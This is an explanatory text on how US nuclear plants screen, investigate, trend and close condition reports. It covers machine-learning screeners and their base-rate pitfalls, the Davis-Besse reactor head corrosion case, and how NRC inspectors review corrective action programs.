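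Someone also adds trend codes, short labels for the kind of problem, so that reports can be counted later. The codes often come from lists published by INPO and its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. One report may need several codes. The generator's second failure, for example, is an equipment failure and a repeat, and it may also turn out to be a maintenance error. A separate review checks whether a failure stopped the equipment from doing the job the plant relies on it to do. The NRC's Maintenance Rule requires plants to monitor important equipment for such failures.

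For the invented reports, the decisions might look like this.

| Report | Control room | Committee's classification | Response | Owner and due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor lamp | No safety system affected | Not adverse to quality | Replace the lamp, no analysis | Maintenance, within a few weeks |
| Mislabeled valve | Operable, both valves in the right position | CAQ, low significance | New label, check of nearby labels, trend code | Operations, before anyone next uses either valve |
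| Pump vibration | Operable only if engineers can show that it would run for 30 days | CAQ, middle level | Analysis of the vibration, extra tests | Engineering, within days, with a repair plan before the next test |
| Generator's second failure | Inoperable | Significant CAQ | Root cause analysis and action to prevent repetition | A senior manager, with the generator back in 72 hours and the analysis in about a month |

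The lamp report leaves the program almost at once. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, recommends that plants treat a job like this as minor maintenance if it needs no detailed plan and doesn't raise the risk of disrupting plant operation. A "fix-it-now" team does most of this work, according to NEI's *Utilizing Minor Maintenance*.

The other three could each end up in a different row. The wrong label would be part of a much more serious event if an operator had already trusted it and closed the valve that feeds an emergency pump. The pump would move up a level if the engineers found that its bearings wore only while it ran.

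The committee classified the diesel generator's first failure as an ordinary condition adverse to quality (CAQ), and a technician replaced a relay. The second failure looks different only if someone connects it to the first. If the first report called the machine "diesel A" and the second uses an equipment number, a quick search may not find the match, and the committee could order another relay replacement. A member who remembers the first failure can prevent this, but members change jobs and go on vacation, so both reports need equipment numbers.

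The committee also chooses an owner for each report. According to EPRI, plants spend little time on this choice and often get it wrong, and departments are used to passing reports on to one another. This does no harm when the report is about a lamp. But if the pump's report goes to maintenance on Friday and maintenance sends it to engineering on Tuesday, four days pass without anyone working out whether the pump will last.

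### Moving small problems out of the program

In the years after 2015, cheap natural gas was pushing down electricity prices, and some reactors were losing money. NEI ran a campaign to cut the industry's costs, including those of the corrective action program. In a 2016 bulletin, *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, NEI asked plants to cut administrative requirements by keeping the most significant issues in the program and sending lesser ones to other approved processes.

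NEI 16-07, *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Efficiency*, turned this idea into detailed guidance. NEI also called it CAP-2, according to a 2017 NRC meeting summary. NEI sent a draft to the NRC in May 2017. NEI intended the guidance to standardize how plants find, track and resolve problems, and to make it easier for workers to identify and address them, according to the NRC's *Receipt of Nuclear Energy Institute Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07, Revision A* (2017).

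Under the draft, a plant could handle some CAQs, and some conditions that violated other regulations, through approved processes outside the CAP. A worker could enter such a problem directly into one of those processes without writing a CAP condition report. The mislabeled valve might go straight to the group that makes labels, and the pump's vibration to the engineers who run the pump tests. The generator problem would stay in the CAP.

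There is a reasonable case for eliminating duplicate records. At many plants, a leaking seal produces both a condition report and a maintenance work order, each with its own owner, due date and closing review. If 5,000 of the hypothetical plant's 8,000 reports have such a duplicate, and each duplicate takes an hour, the duplicates take 5,000 hours a year, the time of two or three employees. Eliminating them would also give managers less to read, which might help them notice the generator.

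The NRC staff reviewed the draft, although NEI had not asked for a formal review. They sent NEI their comments in a letter, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft* (December 2017). One concern was that spreading CAQs across several processes could make it harder for plants and the NRC to see bad trends and growing backlogs. Managers had the same difficulty before plants merged their separate reporting systems. The staff added that a CAQ moved to another process is still subject to Appendix B, so that process must meet the same quality requirements as the CAP.

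The NRC staff also objected to a matrix in the draft for deciding when a plant should perform a root cause analysis, the most thorough kind of investigation. For a significant condition, the matrix called for one only if the risk was high and the cause was unclear or complex, and otherwise allowed a lesser investigation. The staff warned that an inadequate analysis could leave the cause uncorrected, which would violate Criterion XVI. For example, the cause of the generator's first failure seemed clear because the relay was faulty and a new one worked. Only the second failure showed that something else had been damaging the relays.

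Another passage in the draft allowed a plant that could not practically eliminate a significant condition to instead reduce the consequences of its next occurrence to an acceptable level. The staff replied by quoting the words "to preclude repetition" from Criterion XVI. The NRC's remaining concern was that plants would consider only Criterion XVI and overlook other rules that rely on their corrective action programs, including those on security and workers' fitness for duty.

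In the letter, the NRC took the overall position that it "does not endorse, accept, or reject NEI 16-07", so a plant that adopted the guidance would gain no protection from it if an inspector found a violation. The staff's comments apply to the May 2017 draft, which NEI could still change.

It is less clear how many plants adopted the approach. A second bulletin, NEI's *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability*, told station leaders to adopt common practices and tools to improve issue resolution and reduce paperwork, but it names no plants. South Texas may be an example, since its sharp drop in report numbers and its separate procedure for conditions not adverse to quality would both fit with a plant that had begun to move small matters elsewhere. But the inspectors did not connect either to NEI, and such a procedure is more cautious than moving CAQs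 out of the program, the step that worried the NRC staff.

A plant can also miss trends when all its records are in one place. Inspectors at South Texas noted that its departments had not made full use of a process for analyzing their trends twice a year. The plant replied that it was using an algorithm to look for trends across the site and was considering it for departments too. Software that can search several databases would weaken the NRC staff's objection to scattered records, provided that every process describes a part such as a pump seal in roughly the same way.

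The NRC has since written its inspection procedure to cover both arrangements. The current version lets inspectors examine any licensee process that deals with deficiencies in risk-significant equipment or in compliance, including the work management system. Inspectors can therefore still ask about the valve label if a plant moves it out of the CAP.

### Software that reads the reports

Researchers have been testing whether software can do some of the screening. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed MIRACLE, a tool that reads a condition report and produces a confidence score for whether it describes a CAQ. In *MIRACLE*, the laboratory's product description, Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues claim savings equivalent to several full-time staff and a performance "5% better than other solutions in the market". They do not name the other products, the data or the measure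 of performance, so the performance claim is hard to use. The committee's meetings take only about one employee's time at the invented plant, so savings of that size would have to come partly from other work.

Tools like this learn from a plant's own past decisions. EPRI estimates that most plants have tens of thousands of old condition reports covering several years, each with the level, owner and other choices that people made at the time. Developers train the software to reproduce these choices from the text of the report. If past committees routinely ranked reports of labeling errors too low, the software will do the same, and a test against the old decisions will count it as correct. EPRI mentions many inaccuracies and inconsistencies in the old records, especially in borderline cases.

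Developers also have to remove anything that people added to the record after screening. For example, if the old records of significant reports all contain a root cause analysis number, a program that uses this field will identify nearly every significant report in testing but fail with new reports, which don't have the number yet.

Some plants tried writing rules by hand instead, for example by flagging any report that mentions the high-pressure safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor after a leak. EPRI points out that this rule would also flag a report that an operator arrived late for training on that system. Adding rules for such exceptions soon takes a lot of work, and EPRI concludes that even simple machine learning does better almost every time. The EPRI author has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the example is convincing by itself.

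One utility, which EPRI calls Utility G, tested a neural network on the Maintenance Rule review. Its engineers were reading every report of an equipment failure and deciding whether the failure had stopped the equipment from doing its job, with "yes", "no" and "indeterminate" as the possible answers. The network had to separate "no" from "indeterminate", using the report's text and data about the report and the equipment. EPRI estimates that the first version could have automated about 40 percent of the decisions. That estimate measures how much of the work the software could take over, not how many real failures it would dismiss. At first, Utility G only displayed the network's answer beside each report for the engineers to review and comment on.

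EPRI estimates that building one yes-or-no classifier of this kind takes 370 hours of work and costs $46,250. A full system might need five or more models, which alone would cost at least $300,000 to $450,000 over five years. The savings would be tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. On those figures, a plant that automated only a small part of the process might never get its money back.

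*A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports more precise results for a related task, finding events that could start an accident while a reactor is shut down. The first program removed more than 97 percent of the records that do not describe such events. A second program, built on a language model called BERT, sorted the remaining events into four types with an average accuracy of 93.4 percent. Neither figure measures how many real events the filter removed by mistake, which is the most important number for screening. Canada's nuclear regulator also helped fund *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024).

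BERT dates from 2018, and Utility G's network was in use by 2022. Language models have improved a lot since then, and a current one would probably interpret a mechanic's shorthand much better. But it would still have to find a few serious reports among thousands of others, and a plant would have trouble measuring how well it did.

### Why rare serious reports are hard to catch

Suppose that 40 of the hypothetical plant's 8,000 reports are significant, which is 0.5 percent instead of the usual 1 percent. An automated screener correctly flags 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The screener's two rates are invented for illustration.

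The screener catches 38 of the 40 significant reports. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 7,960, or about 159. Of the roughly 197 reports it flags in a year, only about one in five is significant. Most flags are wrong because the 2 percent error rate applies to nearly two hundred times as many reports as the 95 percent detection rate.

This screener classifies 98 percent of reports correctly. A screener that never flagged anything would be right 99.5 percent of the time but would miss all 40 significant reports. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a screener of rare events, and a plant should ask a vendor how many significant reports the software missed and how many false flags it raised.

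At this volume, the flags take little time to review. The 197 flags come to fewer than four a week, which a committee can read in minutes. The plant could make the screener more sensitive, so that it caught 99 percent of the significant reports and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. It would then raise about 836 flags a year, or three or four per working day, and miss fewer than one significant report a year on average. The committee would still read only about a tenth of the reports it reads now. But only one flag in 21 would be correct, and reviewers who see mostly false flags may read them less carefully.

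The two misses matter more. One could be the generator report, because the worker's note, "did not start, replaced relay, tested OK", reads like a routine repair. A human reader might miss it for the same reason. If people and software each missed 5 percent of significant reports, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1 in 400. But both rely on the same few words, so they will tend to miss the same reports, and the combined miss rate will be higher.

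EPRI's guide reverses the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative", which can mislead a manager who compares products. It calls a report that the software handled wrongly a false positive, and a report that the software left to people but could have handled correctly a false negative. A false negative therefore only adds some labor. A missed generator failure, which would usually be called a false negative, is a false positive in the guide, and EPRI lists repeat events and equipment failures among the possible consequences of false positives. EPRI also notes that people make the same errors when they screen by hand.

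The plant would also have trouble finding out how many significant reports its screener misses. If it ran the software alongside the committee for a trial year and the software caught 38 of 40 significant reports, the sample would be so small that the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 percent. Even if the software caught all 40, its true miss rate could be as high as 7 percent. The plant could add older reports, and 50,000 of them would contain about 250 significant ones at the same rate. But the developers also need those to train the software, and they can't properly test it on reports they used for training.

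Spot checks after the software goes into use are even weaker. In a normal year, the software would leave about 7,800 reports unflagged, and 2 of them would be significant. A reviewer who reread 500 of the unflagged reports at random would have about a 12 percent chance of finding at least one of the 2.

A plant can reduce the number of significant reports the software misses by deciding in advance which reports it may handle alone. Suppose the plant sends every report about safety equipment to the committee, and that 5,000 of the 8,000 reports concern other things, including 4 of the 40 significant ones. If the software still caught 95 percent of significant reports, it would miss about one every five years instead of two a year. The committee would read 3,000 reports plus the flagged ones, well under half of what it reads now. This works only if reports identify the equipment. If a mechanic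 writes just "water under pump", the software alone could end up handling a leak from an emergency pump.

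## Finding causes, fixing problems and closing reports

After screening, a report's owner must fix the problem before closing the report, and sometimes must also find the cause. Most of the invented plant's 8,000 yearly reports, including the one about the corridor lamp, need no investigation.

For a middle-level condition, such as the pump with rising vibration, many plants ask for an apparent cause evaluation, in which one engineer spends a few days working out the most likely cause from evidence that is easy to get. A significant condition calls for a root cause analysis, to satisfy Criterion XVI. A team spends several weeks interviewing people, testing failed parts and looking for the reason the plant let the fault develop.

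### From the failed relay to its cause

For example, an emergency generator might break down twice, and each time a technician finds a failed relay. An engineer doing an apparent cause evaluation might then find that heat damaged the relays. A small heater in the control cabinet, which should come on only in damp weather, was running because its thermostat had stuck. Replacing the thermostat would get the generator working, and many evaluations would end there.

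A root cause team would then ask why nobody had noticed the thermostat. Suppose it finds that technicians checked the thermostat every year until reviewers looking for savings deleted the check three years ago. The reviewers deleted tasks that had rarely found a fault, without considering what would happen if a fault went unnoticed. The team could keep asking why, moving from the cost review to the company's budget and then to the price of electricity, which nobody at the plant can change. The team can sensibly stop at the last cause that the plant controls and whose removal would have prevented the failure.

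The team also looks beyond the one generator. To find the extent of condition, it looks for the same fault elsewhere, so someone checks the thermostat on the second generator. To find the extent of cause, it looks for anything else the same cause may have damaged, so someone goes through every other task that the cost review deleted. These might include a test of the batteries that power the control room instruments, and a search limited to stuck thermostats would miss a problem with those batteries.

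Replacing the relays and thermostat corrects the condition, but the plant could still delete another important check in the same kind of review. The corrective action to preclude repetition (CAPR) therefore has to change the review. The plant could restore the deleted check and require an engineer to write down what a task protects before anyone can delete it. Reminding reviewers to be careful would be much weaker, because it would depend on people remembering the reminder.

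FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) is the root cause report on the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. FENOC, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plant, sent it to the NRC about six weeks after workers found the damage. The team first listed evidence to preserve, then drew up a timeline and a chart of events and causes, interviewed staff, and reviewed what had happened at other plants. It considered the extent of condition separately for the corrosion and for the management problems behind it. Five of the seven investigators worked at Davis-Besse, so they knew the plant well but may have had to judge decisions made by close colleagues. The leader came from another FENOC plant. The report recommended corrective actions, but FENOC did not yet commit to any of them because it was still developing its plans.

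### Checking whether the fix worked

Some months after the plant completes a CAPR, someone should do an effectiveness review to check whether it worked. If the generator hasn't failed again, that is only weak evidence that the repair worked. The generator was failing about one monthly test in seven, so even if the repair had done nothing, the generator would have about a 40 percent chance of passing all of the next six tests. The plant would need 20 successful tests in a row, which take more than a year and a half, to bring that chance below 5 percent.

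The plant can learn more, and sooner, by checking the cause. A temperature recorder in the cabinet would show within days whether the heater still runs when it shouldn't. To check the CAPR, a reviewer could sample the tasks deleted since the procedure changed and see whether an engineer wrote down what each one protected.

Corrective actions can also change after they are agreed on. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Supplemental Inspection Corrective Actions* (2019) examined the actions that licensees planned after findings or indicators worse than Green. A licensee can change such an action in its corrective action program without telling the NRC. The auditors learned of one case in which the actions had reportedly changed so much that they no longer met the original intent. Of the 25 inspection reports they analyzed, 14 described the planned actions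 in too little detail for a reader to understand them. An inspector relying on one of those 14 reports would have trouble noticing a later change.

### When a repair joins the maintenance schedule

Many fixes are maintenance jobs, so the owner of the report requests a work order. At some plants the owner can then close the condition report and leave only the work order open. This avoids a duplicate record, but it moves the job into a system with different priorities. Maintenance planners schedule work around the parts and people available and which equipment operators can take out of service together. A planner who postpones a job by three months may not know why it had its original date.

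Suppose engineers decide that the emergency cooling pump is fit to run for now but want its bearings replaced before the next quarterly test. If the vibration keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach about 0.48 inches per second after one quarter, 0.67 after two and 0.93 after three. The limit is 0.70, so although each postponement adds the same three months, the plant could not count on the pump after three quarters. The engineers approved the pump only for a limited time, so anyone who wants to postpone the job should have to ask them again.

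Some repairs are possible only while the reactor is shut down, and US reactors usually refuel every 18 or 24 months. A job that misses one refueling outage waits for the next. The average refueling outage shortened from 104 days in 1990 to 38 days in 2005, according to industry figures that Lochbaum (2006) cites in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, his study of long shutdowns for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Shorter outages leave less time to deal with problems found late, such as a stain somebody notices when the reactor is already open.

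### How ten small reports become one finding

To see what trend codes can show, suppose the invented plant receives these ten reports over ten months. All are about equipment with no safety role, and the committee gives each one the lowest level.

| Reported by | What the worker saw | Code for the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Office ventilation fan squeals when it starts | Noise |
| Operations | Brown drip under a fan motor in the turbine building | Leak |
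| Maintenance | Sump pump bearing worn out after one year instead of five | Wear |
| Operations | Water treatment pump hot near its bearing | Temperature |
| Radiation protection | Bearing seized in an air sampler | Failure |
| Maintenance | Grease gun in the tool room has no label | Labeling |
| Engineering | Thermal camera shows a hot bearing on a cooling fan | Temperature |
| Chemistry | Worn bearing makes a sampling pump vibrate | Vibration |
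| Stores | Two kinds of grease in similar drums on one shelf | Storage |
| Operations | Grease oozing from the bearing of a standby motor | Leak |

No symptom appears more than twice, so counting the symptom codes would not reveal a pattern. But if the plant also codes the part involved, and someone has looked closely enough to code the squeal and the brown drip as bearing problems, eight of the ten reports share a code.

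Suppose the plant normally gets about three bearing reports in ten months. By chance alone, it would get eight or more in only about 1.2 percent of ten-month periods. But a plant that tracks 200 codes with similar counts should expect two or three of them to look this unusual in any ten months, so the count is only a reason for an engineer to spend a few hours on the eight machines.

The engineer finds in the machines' lubrication records that the stores department switched to a cheaper grease ten months ago. The new grease doesn't mix with the old one, and the blend turns soft and runs out of the bearings. Crews have put the new grease into 60 of the plant's 300 greased machines, and all eight troubled machines are among the 60. If the grease were irrelevant, the chance of that would be less than one in 300,000. The unlabeled grease gun and the similar drums, which nobody had coded as bearing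 problems, help explain why the crews didn't notice the change.

The engineer writes a new condition report that covers all 60 machines. One of them is the emergency cooling pump, whose vibration has been rising for nine months. Evaluators looking at the pump alone might have attributed the vibration to ordinary wear and recommended new bearings, which a crew would then have packed with grease from the same drums.

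NRC inspectors look for trends at each plant twice a year. The NRC's current inspection procedure refers them to records such as lists of repeated maintenance and of equipment faults that operators work around. It also lists signs that a plant has come to accept worn or faulty equipment, such as looser acceptance criteria and repeated work orders for the same job.

### Telling the reporter what happened

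A worker who files a report should hear back at least twice. After screening, the plant can automatically send the report's level, owner and due date. When the report closes, the owner can add a sentence or two about what they found and did. At five minutes each, writing these notes for 8,000 reports a year would take about 670 hours, or a third of one employee's time.

Telling people how their reports were resolved keeps them willing to report, and it also lets them catch mistakes. For example, an engineer might close a report of water under a pump as condensation, but the mechanic who saw the water may know that it was warm. The mechanic can correct the mistake only if the plant sends the explanation, rather than just a notice that the report was closed with no further action, and makes it easy to reopen the report.

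When a report contributes to a trend, the useful feedback for the person who filed it comes later. In the grease example, a clerk who complained about a squealing office fan helped the plant find a fault in an emergency pump. Unless someone tells the clerk, he or she will know only that the plant gave the complaint its lowest ranking.

### How many reports stay open

Managers and inspectors often watch the backlog, the number of reports still waiting for action. If reports arrive and close at the same steady rate, the backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a report stays open (Little's law). Suppose that 2,000 of the invented plant's 8,000 yearly reports, about 5.5 a day, need action that takes time. If they stay open for an average of 90 days, the plant has about 490 open reports. At 180 days it has about 990.

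In both cases the plant closes 5.5 reports a day, so a manager who counts only closures wouldn't see that problems are waiting twice as long.

The average can also hide a small share of reports that stay open for years. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 close in 45 days and the other 100 take three years. The average is only about 98 days, and the backlog is about 530. But 300 of those 530 are the slow reports, which may be waiting for an outage, an expensive part or a decision nobody wants to make.

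A plant can shrink its backlog of open reports without fixing problems any sooner. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 reports are for repairs that take 180 days on average, and the plant closes each of these reports after 10 days, when maintenance accepts the work order. The other 800 stay open for 90 days and close when workers finish the job. The corrective action program would list about 230 open reports, while about 790 problems were still waiting for a fix. Counting all uncorrected problems, whichever system tracks them, would avoid this.

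### Davis-Besse

Staff at Davis-Besse wrote reports about boric acid for years before they found the cavity in the reactor lid. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) gives the fullest account of what happened to those reports. The task force interviewed plant staff and watched the plant's inspection videotapes.

Sixty-nine nozzles pass through the lid, or head, and most of them hold the drives that move the control rods. The water inside the reactor is at about 2,150 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. When this water leaks, it flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry white crystals do little harm to steel, but a wet solution can corrode it quickly, by as much as four inches a year in tests that imitated a nozzle leak. Rust from the steel then turns the deposits red or brown.

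Boric acid could reach the head from the flanges, which are bolted joints above it, or from a cracked nozzle. The flanges had leaked from time to time for years, and the staff regarded this as a nuisance. A nozzle crack was far more serious because it would breach the reactor's pressure boundary, and the plant's technical specifications required an immediate shutdown for any such leak. The staff repeatedly attributed the deposits to the flanges.

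They also had trouble seeing the head, because the camera they pushed through small holes near its edge could not reach most of the center. In March 1990 the plant opened a request to cut larger access openings. It cancelled the request in 1992, reasoning that the cameras and the cleaning had worked well enough. It opened a new request in 1994 and then deferred the work at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost, the task force concluded.

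In 1993 the owners of reactors of this design predicted that a leaking nozzle would leave a large deposit of boric acid and could corrode the head. They and the NRC expected inspections to reveal a leak in time. Davis-Besse closed its tracking item on the issue, stating that the staff would inspect properly during the 1994 outage. That March an engineer reported that the plant might have closed the item wrongly. The plant closed the engineer's report in May, partly because the NRC had only recommended an enhanced inspection.

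In 1996 an engineer reported rust-colored deposits around nozzle 67, near the edge of the head. He noted that the camera could reach only 50 to 60 percent of the surface and that it was hard to tell whether the leak came from a flange or a nozzle. Low-threshold reporting is meant to capture uncertain observations like this. Nearly three years later, with the center of the head still unexamined, the plant closed the report, partly on the assumption that dry boric acid would not corrode the hot steel.

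A report from the 1998 outage attributed the deposits to old flange leaks. The staff thought the deposits were old because they were rust-colored, but should have recognized the color as a sign that steel was corroding. The deposits had grown since 1994, even though the staff had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leakage in 1998.

The staff had a direct warning the same year. By October, boric acid had completely dissolved one of the nuts holding together a valve in the reactor's cooling system, and had dissolved 93 percent of another. The plant's corrective actions included an hour of training that covered the meaning of red or brown deposits. Some of the people who later inspected and cleaned the head did not attend, and some who did missed the point. That December the staff found another valve leaking at its stem and planned to deal with that leak alone, without considering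 the extent of condition. They checked the valve's bolted joint only after an NRC inspector prompted them, and found a second leak that ran three quarters of the way around.

Other signs came from the air inside the containment building. Boric acid coated the air coolers, and crews cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The engineer in charge started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as one was finished. The acid also clogged the filters of the monitors that were supposed to detect leaks. Filters that had once lasted a month sometimes needed replacing daily. In 1999 a laboratory found fine iron oxide on the filters and suggested a very small steam leak. The plant installed air filters in the building, moved the monitors' sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often, and asked the NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown when monitors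 were out of service. The NRC agreed. In 2001 another condition report mentioned a plan to find the leak but included no action to make sure anyone carried it out.

By the April 2000 refueling outage, the deposits were so large that the camera got stuck in them, and people on the videotape sound astonished. Staff wrote two condition reports. One engineer started a corrosion checklist, noted leakage that had not been there in 1998 and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the checklist. Another record described the drive on nozzle 3 as very probably leaking.

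Crews washed the head with pressurized hot water for a day. Other workers then removed the washing equipment without consulting the engineer who led the job, and the head went back on the reactor that day, as scheduled. Deposits remained near its center. The cleaning paperwork recorded no deviations, and the plant's evaluation reported no corrosion damage. The task force found no sign that anyone had inspected the center of the head after the cleaning. The plant's quality auditors, who had relied on the condition report and had seen neither the head nor the videotape, praised the engineers for their "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head.

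Davis-Besse restarted and ran for almost two more years. In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait for its spring outage. The NRC began preparing a shutdown order, then let the plant run until February 16, 2002. On March 5, after machining a cracked part out of nozzle 3, workers saw the nozzle tip sideways, which solid steel around it would have prevented. A cavity beside it covered 20 to 30 square inches, and FENOC measured the steel lining that remained there at about 0.3 inches thick on average. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a short account based on the task force's report, describes the discovery as accidental.

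In May 2002, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002) summarized FENOC's explanation for the NRC: inadequate inspection of the head had prevented early detection of the leaking nozzle, so the corrosion had continued for a long time. This is true, but a root cause team would still have to ask why the inspections were inadequate.

The NRC task force found that the plant had treated boric acid on the head as dirt to clean off rather than as a sign of damage, and that crews had removed only as much as the outage schedule allowed. The number of engineers had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. More than half of the system engineers had less than three years' experience in the job, and the person who coordinated the boric acid program also looked after several safety systems. The plant often assigned a problem's solution to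 whoever had reported it, so some overworked staff stopped entering problems in the program. Someone raised a concern with the plant's employee concerns program about how thoroughly crews had cleaned the head in 2000, but the program apparently never processed it as a concern. Managers believed until March 2002 that their corrective action program was working well, but they had misclassified some significant problems as routine.

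These signs are easier to connect when one knows about the cavity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy said that the plant had recognized all the symptoms but that "no collective significance was recognised", and that it was unclear whether they could have led to the cavity's discovery in time. The NRC also knew about many of the symptoms but did not connect them. Its senior resident inspector learned of deposits on the head in spring 2000 and did not tell his supervisor.

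Even without hindsight, the plant had reason to suspect a leak. The engineer who wrote the 1996 report had named a nozzle leak as a possibility, and the reactor owners had predicted the deposits and the corrosion in 1993. A thorough inspection of the center of the head would have tested the idea, but it required either the access openings that the plant kept deferring or cleaning the head until the steel was visible. The task force judged that the plant should have found the damage no later than spring 2000.

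A lower reporting threshold would probably have helped only a little. The missing reports matter, but the plant already had enough reports to justify the inspection. It lacked someone responsible for the inspection, with the time and authority to carry it out before the reactor restarted, and a rule against closing the 1996 report until the inspection was done.

### Other long shutdowns

Davis-Besse did not restart until March 2004. Its outage is the most recent in a review by Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who had worked in the industry for nearly 20 years. He set out to list every US power reactor that had restarted after an outage of at least a year, and counted 51 such outages at 41 of the 130 reactors that the government had licensed. He attributed 4 to damage from an event such as a fire and 11 to the repair or replacement of a large component. He called the other 36 safety restoration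 outages, in which owners had to fix dozens or hundreds of faults that had built up over time. These include the outages at both South Texas reactors that began in 1993.

Lochbaum blames these outages on inadequate corrective action programs. This is plausible, since a program that finds and fixes problems promptly shouldn't leave a plant with a year's worth of repairs. But he classifies an outage as safety restoration because faults had accumulated, which is already close to saying that the program had failed. Some outages in the group also fit the explanation poorly. Three Mile Island Unit 1 was already shut for refueling when its twin had the 1979 accident. The NRC then kept it shut, and its outage lasted 6.6 years in all.

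His choice of cases is a larger problem. He counted only outages that ended in a restart, which leaves out reactors that closed for good and may have had the worst programs. Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut shut down in 1995 and never ran again, so only its two sister reactors are on the list. Yet the list includes Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama, which had been shut since 1985 and had not restarted when he wrote. And since every case had a long outage, the review cannot show that the other 89 reactors had better programs. That would require rating the programs at all the reactors first and then seeing which ones got into trouble.

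The 36 outages amount to about 25 episodes if reactors that shut down together at one site are counted once. Nine outages of this kind began between 1996 and 2005, down from 17 in the previous ten years. Lochbaum wrote that this kind was "booming" because it made up all the long outages that began in those nine years' worth of data, but its share rose because the other kinds had disappeared. Only one of the nine, at Davis-Besse, began after the Reactor Oversight Process did.

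*Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), analyzed the NRC's results for all 103 operating reactors from 2001 to 2005. It found that the poorer performers tended to have weaknesses in human performance and in identifying and resolving problems. GAO also studied 11 reactors at six sites more closely, though it did not choose them at random. NRC inspectors at those sites said that a plant's decline often resulted from an ineffective corrective action program, human performance problems or complacent managers.

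The association is partly built in, because a plant with more findings has more chances to show a weakness in resolving problems. It also does not show which came first. It is consistent with the NRC staff's 2014 conclusion that cross-cutting issues had not come before a decline, if inspectors usually notice a weak program only after equipment problems have begun.

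## How the NRC inspects the program

The NRC examines corrective action programs directly, under Inspection Procedure 71152, because inspectors who wait for equipment to fail tend to notice a weak program late. The version of the procedure in force since September 1, 2026 has four parts: a short review within the baseline inspections, a trend review twice a year, a closer follow-up of selected issues each year, and a visit by a small team every three years. Resident inspectors also look through new condition reports as part of their daily work, under separate guidance.

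### From the daily reading to the team visit

Appendix D of Inspection Manual Chapter 2515 gives guidance on how resident inspectors keep up with the state of their plant, including the daily reading of condition reports. The invented plant receives about 32 reports per working day. At a minute each, reading them all would take a resident about half an hour a day, or some 130 hours a year. A resident who does this builds up a memory of the plant, and may recognize the emergency generator's second failure even if the screening committee does not. The resident can then go and look at the generator the same morning. But the reading helps only if residents pass on what they learn, which the senior resident at Davis-Besse did not do.

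Most baseline inspections cover one subject, such as fire protection or radiation safety, and inspectors spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on each one checking how the plant handles its own problems in that area. The NRC wants them to compare the problems they find with those the plant has already recorded. For example, an inspector might find 12 deficiencies in the emergency pump rooms and look up each one in the plant's database. If 9 are there, the plant's workers had reported about three quarters of the visible problems. With a sample of 12, the true share could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent, and inspectors do not have to calculate an estimate. But the comparison is one of the few ways to learn about problems that nobody reported, because the inspector starts with the equipment rather than the reports.

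Inspectors have 20 to 24 hours a year for trend reviews, or about 11 hours per half-year. The invented plant receives 4,000 reports each half-year, so an inspector reading them all would have about 10 seconds for each. Inspectors therefore have to work from the plant's own trend codes, repair lists and audits, and they will have trouble seeing a pattern that the plant has coded badly, such as the ten reports about grease. They may point out that several findings share a cause, but they should not combine them into a more serious finding.

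Inspectors examine individual problems most closely in the annual follow-up. They choose seven to nine problems a year and have 90 to 110 hours in total, or 12 to 13 hours for each. That is enough time to read the engineers' analysis of a vibrating pump, check whether the crew replaced the bearings on time, and ask the reason for any delay. The plant's resident inspectors can do this work, as can residents from another site or specialists from a regional office or headquarters. One of the follow-ups must cover any White finding that the plant identified itself.

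Every three years, a team of inspectors, usually two, evaluates the corrective action program as a whole. The team requests documents in advance and reads some of them in the office. It has 64 to 81 hours for the inspection, which the NRC describes as a one-week visit. The team draws on everything that resident inspectors and other inspectors have recorded about the program since the last team inspection.

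The team must also confirm that the program meets the minimum standard for the plant to stay in the Reactor Oversight Process, and the NRC puts the result in the cover letter of the team's report. The oversight process depends on this judgment because the NRC leaves most minor problems to the plant. The team can check the program against rules that include Appendix B and any industry guidance the plant has committed to follow. The list includes NEI 16-07, the guidance on moving small problems out of the program, although the NRC has not endorsed it.

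### How inspectors choose what to read

Inspectors use the plant's risk models to choose samples from the equipment that matters most, and they try to cover all seven cornerstones. Because the samples are not random, their results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the program as a whole. Inspectors can start from earlier violations, event reports, audits, cause analyses, or lists of faults that operators have to work around. They can also look at problems in the parent company's database, since a fault at one of its plants may exist at the others, and at problems that INPO has raised, if the plant has recorded them. When they review problems raised through an employee concerns program, they have to protect the information from plant staff who are not entitled to see it.

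The team has to look back at least five years for some of its samples. The NRC recommends this for problems that develop with age, such as pipe erosion, failing electronic parts and boric acid buildup. At Davis-Besse, a reviewer comparing the reports from 1996, 1998 and 2000 could have seen that the deposits were growing while the explanation stayed the same.

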